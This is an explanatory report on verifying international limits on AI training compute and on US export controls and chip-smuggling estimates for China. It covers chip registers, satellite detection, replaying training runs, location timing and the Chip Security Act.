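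Koonin's developer with "a credit card and a cloud account" would also need a lot of money. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 10,000 of them would cost more than $300 million. Renting chips costs less up front, but then the cloud company knows who is using them.

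### Four useful properties

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can regulate AI through computing hardware because they can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because very few firms make it. Inspectors can detect a large data centre by its size and its power and cooling equipment. In 2023, only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts.

Compute is excludable because a chip can do only so much work per second, and whoever has the chip can disconnect everyone else. If hackers break in and use the chips, the owner can cut off their access, but the owner can't take back a file that hackers have copied.

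Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each type is. From those figures they can estimate how long a training run would take. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers:

**training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak speed achieved)**

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format that developers often use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of their peak speed. Then 10,000 H100s do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 25 million seconds, or about 289 days.

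The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties. It gives data and algorithms no "high" ratings, and trained models only one, for concentration. Physical form alone does not explain compute's ratings, because carbon nanotubes are also physical, yet inspectors struggle to detect them and cannot rely on watching a small group of suppliers.

Past computing is also harder to detect than past uranium enrichment. Nuclear inspectors can use swabs to pick up particles from uranium enriched years ago, but a chip keeps no trace of a finished calculation unless someone recorded it. An inspector who finds a data centre still does not know whether it trained a banned model, ran a chatbot or forecast the weather. Most data centres mix AI with other work.

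### Very few firms

An AI chip starts as a design, usually from Nvidia, which had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and his co-authors wrote in 2024. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds up the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon.

The fab draws the finest patterns with an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light of a very short wavelength to project the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost all of the most advanced chips.

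The processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. Finally, a packaging plant joins the memory and the processor into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative at a comparable scale.

A regulator who could watch a few companies would know about nearly every new AI chip, and governments that agreed to stop production would have only a handful of plants to close. Chip production is a better chokepoint than DNA synthesis, where new suppliers can enter the market much more easily. The chokepoint exists because the chips are hard to make, a difficulty that a rival with enough money and time might overcome. Sastry and colleagues accept that the supply chain could become less concentrated, and that some people think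 a company could already make high-end chips without EUV machines, though less efficiently.

A chokepoint in production also does nothing about chips that companies have already sold. The world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips by the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. (Some chips have also reached buyers whom governments meant to exclude, which is a matter for export controls.)

### Registers, meters and repeat runs

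Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, compared eight proposals for policing an international AI agreement. They divide this policing into three jobs: tracking new chips from the factory, finding existing chips, and checking how people use the chips in monitored buildings.

A chip register would help inspectors track new chips by listing each one's owner and location from the factory onwards. Inspectors could then check the list against the racks in a data centre. The register should be more accurate than France's register of nanomaterials, because each chip is a separate object of a known type and most chips would first be registered at a few factories.

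Inspectors would also need to check what the chips were doing. The easiest source to use is the records that cloud companies already keep for billing. These include how many chips each customer used and for how long, but they don't cover companies that own the chips they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty possible hardware checks by how close they are to working, and counts billing records among the checks that regulators could use today.

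Power readings are also available now, but they are crude. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts. A meter would easily register that, but a climate simulation or a financial model can use as much power. Nobody has published an estimate of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

Software can identify AI training more accurately by combining data on power use with data on network traffic and the activity of individual chips. Such classifiers have reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The users in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested how accurate the classifiers are when a user tries to cheat.

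Re-running declared work is a more direct check. Under a scheme that Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data it used. An inspector picks a stage at random, starts from the saved weights, repeats the calculation with the recorded data and checks that the result closely matches the next saved copy. The inspector does not have to repeat everything:

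**chance of finding a false stage = 1 − (1 − share of stages that are false)^(number of stages checked)**

If a developer divided its training into 1,000 stages and falsified 5% of them, an inspector who repeated 60 stages would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified stage. Repeating them would take 6% as much computation as the original training. But the check covers only the work the developer declared, and the developer might also have done other work on other chips or at other times.

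To rule that out, somebody has to account for all the chip time, much as nuclear inspectors account for all the plutonium. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours it took and whether it was research or work for customers. The aim is to verify that companies have moved compute away from making more capable models. They concede that a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%.

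Even a 6% error could matter a great deal at a large company. If that meant 6% of the work done by a million H100s could differ from the log, the difference would equal the work of 60,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 48 days. Inspectors have the same difficulty at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, where a small percentage error in measuring plutonium can amount to a large quantity of material.

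Some companies are willing to disclose part of this voluntarily. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic names its compute allocation as one of three things it wants the public to be able to follow, and says it plans to let outside evaluators check the figures.

The law does not yet require such thorough checks. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari points out that the EU, like the United States and Britain, has no independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

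### What a satellite can see

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared chips is the hardest of the three jobs. Satellites can do much of this work for large sites. A data centre with the capacity of about 10,000 H100 chips draws roughly 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Operators usually remove this heat with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place at a site that takes up only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

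At a tenth of that size, a data centre can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a hotel. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and the container doesn't look distinctive from above.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to inspect individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres exceeded 0.1 megawatts, the power that a hundred H100s need. Millions of ordinary businesses also use that much electricity.

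The limit of about 10 megawatts is based mainly on one piece of open research, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to find data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the other four, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are not much evidence about small sites, because a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller data centres, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. But the limit applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not fully rule out that a state could hide a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think it would be difficult.

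The satellite limit will also shift as chips improve, because the amount of cooling equipment a site needs depends on its power use rather than its computation. If a new chip does twice as much computation per watt as an H100, a 10-megawatt site will have the capacity of 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000.

Investigators can also start their search with sales records. Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

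That is an impressive result for a research group with no power to demand documents. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you where it is, and Epoch AI, which had looked only for the largest sites, had located the buildings that house only 15% of the chips. A million missing chips would also be far more than a banned training run would need. Together in one place, they would draw about a gigawatt, and a satellite could easily find the site, so the worry is mainly about smaller groups of chips.

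### Where treaties would draw the line

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the lowest limit. The other three proposals are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

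| Proposal | Licence or monitoring required above | Banned above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not specified | 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years |

The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, partly because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. They think setting the limit too high would be a catastrophe, so they chose one that several existing models already exceed. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for example.

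A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped any model with a public estimate of its training compute. The highest estimate listed by Our World in Data is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. About half the notable models in the underlying database have no estimate, including many of the newest.

A high limit on computation is easier to police than a low one. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take almost 80,000 H100s, and a site with that many should be visible from space. But a site too small for satellites to pick out could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since a thousand H100s would reach that in 29 days.

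Scher and colleagues therefore rely much less on satellites. They would prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group that small is not much of a threat on its own. But inspectors could not find a group of 20 or 50 from the air, so the rule would depend on police work, informants and tracing chips through the supply chain. They think their plan would work technically if states adopted it today, but they say the political will for it does not exist.

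### From 289 days to eight

A fixed limit gets weaker every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table shows the effect on a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today if that rate continues and the chips stay the same.

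| | FLOP needed | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 80 days | 2.2 years |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 days | 13 days | 134 days |

After two years, a site that a satellite would probably miss could train the model in less than three months. After three years, a container's worth of chips could do it in about four and a half months, and the whole run would be below even the 10²⁴ limit. The amount of uranium that a bomb needs does not shrink like this, because it depends on physics as well as design, so the IAEA does not have to cut its significant quantity by five-sixths every year.

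The table probably overstates how quickly a small, secret project could catch up. Some of the most important improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, according to research described in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). A secret project would also have to learn about the improvements, and leading companies no longer publish many of theirs.

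The most recent evidence suggests that the threshold is falling at least as fast as expected. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. These included some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. Leading models can therefore differ about tenfold or more in training computation, and ranking their abilities by the size of their training runs would give the wrong order.

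On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the figure "really bad news" for most of the proposed agreements to police AI through chips, since a small unmonitored group of chips might become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers had assumed. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that how bad the news is depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. "Most" of Anthropic's models may not include the strongest ones, and Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

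Nesov's point is right, but it implies only a delay. At a sixfold yearly improvement, a model that needs three times as much computation becomes feasible on the same chips about seven months later.

The rate may have changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Since early 2026, the loss on OpenAI's test data has been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of this, and scores on tests of what the models can do have not sped up to match, so it is too early to raise the sixfold estimate.

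A treaty could lower its limit each year, but inspectors would then have to watch more sites, many of them too small to detect. The treaty could also try to slow the improvements by restricting research, but that would be very hard to verify. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

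Scher lists 28 ways to check on researchers instead, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, and auditors who work inside the laboratories. American nuclear regulators already station inspectors permanently at every nuclear power plant. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people matter for frontier research, which might be few enough to watch. Watching them would still mean supervising what people think and write, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. The task would also change if AI systems took over most of the research, because those systems are easy to copy.

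### Computation outside the training run

Training limits are based on the assumption that one developer does one big calculation in one place. Developers prefer to use a single site because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and fast connections are easiest inside one building. But researchers are working on training methods that need less communication between chips. If those methods become efficient enough for the largest models, a developer could exceed a limit without any single site standing out. Inspectors would then depend more on registers and company records, and less on satellites. Scher suggests that an agreement might prohibit research into such methods because they could undermine verification.

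A model's ability also depends on training that comes after the first stage, pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever led to good results. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses these figures because OpenAI had suggested using pretraining loss to set shared limits on AI development.

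A limit on total FLOP would include reinforcement learning if inspectors could recognise it. That may be difficult, because the model spends much of this stage producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Scher and colleagues want monitors to first determine whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, but the two activities may look too similar for this to work.

Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer or by running many copies and choosing the best result. Limits on training don't cover these methods. An inspector could cap the number of chips a company uses to run models, but Sastry and colleagues note that most AI compute is already used for running models rather than training them. A cap would therefore affect ordinary customers far more than a limit on training would.

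In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) accepts that training computation is only a temporary stand-in for what a model can do. He still defends monitoring it for now, because a large training run takes a lot of chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished.

### What the inspectors would learn

Daley mainly worries that better monitoring reveals more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe explained why inspections of a widely used technology expose so much, and Daley applies their explanation to a possible agreement in which the United States and China each declare large training runs in advance. The data centre that trains a declared model may also serve businesses, spies and the armed forces. To check the declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are calculating. The answers would help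 a rival work out how fast the inspected country could expand its computing power in a crisis, and which sites do military work.

Even a short report might reveal sensitive information. If a laboratory confirmed every week that it had kept to the limit, a rival could combine those reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to work out when the next model was due. The rival could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI, so a government has to consider what records that look harmless today might reveal in the future.

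Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying shares less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The other side responds with better analysis or asks for more access, and both make the first state more fearful. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter checks. A stronger monitoring system could therefore make an agreement less likely.

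This argument is speculative because nobody has yet tried such an agreement. The history of nuclear testing suggests that better monitoring can also have the opposite effect. When seismologists learned to tell explosions from earthquakes at a distance, they removed most of the reason for sending inspectors to the Soviet Union. Satellites that can find large data centres may likewise make some visits unnecessary. But satellites can't show what a chip is calculating, so checking that requires access to the machine or its records.

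Several technical ideas aim to limit what that access reveals. Daley proposes that designers make "filterability" a requirement, meaning that a monitoring channel shows whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and that the inspected state can check what was sent. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow tasks, but he does not think anyone has shown that the approach would work against a hostile state across a whole treaty.

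The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes some of the possible tools:

- **Confidential computing.** Two parties agree on a program, and each supplies data that the other cannot see. The chip gives both of them the result and nothing more. Recent chips can already do this, but probably not securely enough to keep out every government.
- **Sealed meters.** A device attached to the hardware measures power use or the traffic between chips, and sends a warning if anyone tampers with it. It cannot report what the calculation was.
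- **Neutral data centres.** Rivals build and guard a site together and run the most sensitive checks there. An inspector could use such a place to repeat part of a training run without taking the weights home.

Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has internal counters, but its makers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them easy for a hostile owner to tamper with. A purpose-built meter might take up less than 1% of the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. He found that the checks a treaty would need most are generally the furthest from being ready.

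Experts disagree about whether rival states could ever trust hardware of this kind. The most optimistic estimate the UN Scientific Advisory Board heard was that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic expert thought it was impossible. Ansari argues that the meters do not have to be tamper-proof, since the IAEA's seals are not either. It may be enough for inspectors to be able to tell when someone has tampered with a meter.

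Inspectors would also need to detect violations quickly. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of bomb-ready plutonium within a month, but by the sixfold estimate, 10,000 H100s could train today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in eight days by the end of 2028. Daley notes that a system which catches a banned training run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants checks to run during training. He also wants experts from both countries to start testing equipment together before their governments settle on negotiating positions, since scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban.

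Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors constant physical access to existing chips rather than wait for new ones. This is probably the most reliable check available, but it would also reveal the most to a rival.

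## How well have export controls on AI chips worked?

The United States has spent four years trying to keep advanced AI chips out of China. With no AI treaty yet tried, these export controls are the main real-world test of whether a government can restrict a digital technology through the hardware it needs. They rely on the few companies that make the chips, so they do not need China's consent.

### Four years of changing rules

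The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, released the first rule on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that was both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, which calculated about as fast as an H100 but exchanged data more slowly.

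In October 2023 BIS extended the limits to cover the H800. It also began to require a licence for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes as a measure against circumvention. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies needed for their own AI chips.

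The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that July. In January 2026 it went further and opened the way for sales of the H200, which has the same processor speed as the H100 and more memory. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales. Under a rule published that month, it would decide case by case, provided that an independent laboratory tested each shipment before it left the United States and the exporter listed any remote users in China and seven other places. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) also lists a cap that limits sales to China to half the volume American customers buy. President Trump imposed a 25% duty that month on these chips when they pass through the United States, the law firm Baker McKenzie reports.

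The chips had not become harder to control. The same few companies still made them, and the government could have kept refusing licences. It chose to allow sales, partly because it hoped Chinese companies would keep using American chips.

### Renting a chip in Malaysia

A Chinese company can train a model on a chip in another country by renting it over the internet, without the chip crossing a border. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the position that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that export controls prevented them from buying.

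*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025. That is an upper bound on Chinese use, because other customers rent those chips too.

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to export chips, or to transfer them abroad, if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies this requirement to data centres "wherever located" and to both direct and indirect access. If a data centre abroad takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, the owner or operator needs a licence at that point.

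BIS counts computing power in units of "total processing performance". For each chip, this is the peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The rule applies above 12 million units:

**H100s at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758**

Running at 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about five months to match the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold therefore looks strict for today's largest models. But if training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, in two years 758 H100s could complete a training run that now takes about 27,000.

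The rule has some gaps. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. Rentals from unconnected companies are therefore apparently not counted together. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt but can run on the same chips as a chatbot, so the data centre would have to know what its customer was really doing.

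More importantly, the rule still regulates the movement of hardware. A licence covers the export or transfer of a chip. Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed but not entirely overturned its old position on cloud computing. Chips that never leave the United States therefore seem to fall outside the rule, even if a Chinese company rents them. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22, would address renting more directly.

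The United States can still put pressure on a data centre in another country because its owner will want to buy newer chips. Under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, companies that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau says the rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

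The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of re-export to China. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### How many chips got through

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Some of their evidence came from 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

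More recent estimates are higher. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a figure of more than 450,000 advanced chips for 2024 and 2025, without saying who calculated it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The two figures may be compatible, because newer chips are faster than an H100. They would match if the average smuggled chip were about one and a half times as fast as an H100.

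Both Epoch AI and CNAS used statistical models that build on the cases people have discovered. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations. To estimate the total, a researcher must also judge how much smuggling has escaped notice. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

**total smuggled = amount discovered ÷ share of smuggling that people discover**

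Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% is below the surface. With 300,000 chips discovered, the total would be 600,000 if half are hidden and 3 million if 90% are. The higher figure is nearly twice the top of Epoch AI's range.

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The smuggled chips that have been discovered equal roughly a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, so that supply must be around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled share of China's total would then be about a fifth at the bottom of the estimate's range and well over half at the top.

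Trade records are consistent with large-scale chip smuggling, but they don't prove it because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 100,000 H100s at $500,000 for every 16.

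Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and there have been arrests. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites the case in warning that smugglers may be able to deceive inspectors even during a visit. Singapore has charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips for DeepSeek (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). Some of the chips in deals worth $12 billion between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, may also have gone to China, according to reports described in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

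AI chips are not easy to detect at a border, even though they are physical objects, because they emit no radiation and a crate of AI servers looks much like a crate of ordinary ones. Control is strongest at the factory and weakens with each sale. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and under American law the original seller is generally not responsible for what a reseller does unless the seller knew what the reseller planned.

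BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology, Avellar and Grunewald report. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices may help expose a smuggling ring, but they don't show where all the chips are. The IAEA keeps checking uranium after a country receives it, but no one routinely does this for chips.

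### Timing a chip's reply

The chip itself could help. Modern AI chips contain a secret key with which they can prove their identity over a network. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

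**greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shenzhen. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer, because nobody can make light travel faster.

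Estimating a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a server is less precise than GPS but harder to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. Timing is less useful near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a local server within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, and real networks add delays.

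The equipment would be cheap compared with the chips. The institute estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year, which is less than a single smuggled shipment can be worth.

In October 2026 Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published a comparison of ways to check a chip's location, judging whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. Video inspections, inventory software and asking owners to mail in chips fell short on security. Avellar and Grunewald are more positive about mailing chips in, and rate short-notice requests to do so as highly effective.

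The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what inspections and timing would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than timing. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but its consistency suggests that the difference in cost is large. Timing may still miss chips that an inspector would find. The researchers recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

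Feldgoise says that timing chips' replies has "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running to reply. If a chip never replies, officials learn that something may be wrong but not where the chip is, so they would still need someone to investigate.

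Regulators also can't tell from a chip's location who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This matters more now that the rules cover remote customers. To check those customers, regulators would need something like the audits Avellar and Grunewald propose, which would examine how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer.

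### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on advanced chips that leave the United States. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. That July, the White House also told officials in its AI Action Plan to explore location checks.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposes the bill. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. He says they told him "yeah, of course we can do this", but put nothing in writing. Nvidia did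 not respond to requests for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is not strong evidence on its own, but other evidence supports him. Developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. So the objection that the checks are impossible looks weak.

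Companies argue more convincingly that foreign customers who believe the US government can watch their chips may instead buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. Chinese authorities have already questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain hidden controls, which Nvidia denies. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that chip companies would hold the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would limit what the government learns, but it may not reassure foreign customers.

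The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original. Stronger requirements might not arrive for about four years. Companies could also comply through "periodic" audits instead of location signals, if Commerce allowed it. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, fairly compares these audits unfavourably with nuclear inspectors' short-notice visits.

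In mid-November 2026, Congress was considering whether to add the bill to its annual defence act, with the final text due in December. The bill's main requirement would apply to chips that companies export or transfer after it takes effect, so it would do little about chips already in China.

### Fewer chips, but not much worse models

Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In November 2023, Nvidia told investors that China and other restricted countries had been providing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. With a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, those countries would have had about 4 million. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had fewer than 2 million, including smuggled chips and its own.

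This comparison is crude because revenue is not the same as computing power, and China might have bought fewer American chips anyway to protect its own industry. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the controls substantially reduced China's supply, even with so much smuggling.

Chinese chips have filled part of the gap. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, though Epoch AI describes the supply as scattered among developers and prone to defects. Huawei also depended on a stockpile of processors made by TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) projected that the stockpile would run out within nine months, but that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have enough capacity to replace it. If so, high-bandwidth memory is now a more important chokepoint than processors.

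The controls gave China a strong reason to develop its own chips, and relaxing them has not removed that reason. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that the H200 sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but do not appear to have changed China's drive for self-sufficiency. The United States may therefore have given up some of its advantage without gaining the lasting Chinese dependence it wanted.

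Limits on the performance of each chip also do little unless the government limits the number of chips, because a company can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, studied the possible sale to China of Nvidia's B30A, a proposed chip with about half the performance of its B300. It estimated that a group of B30As would cost only about 20% more than a group of B300s with the same total computing power.

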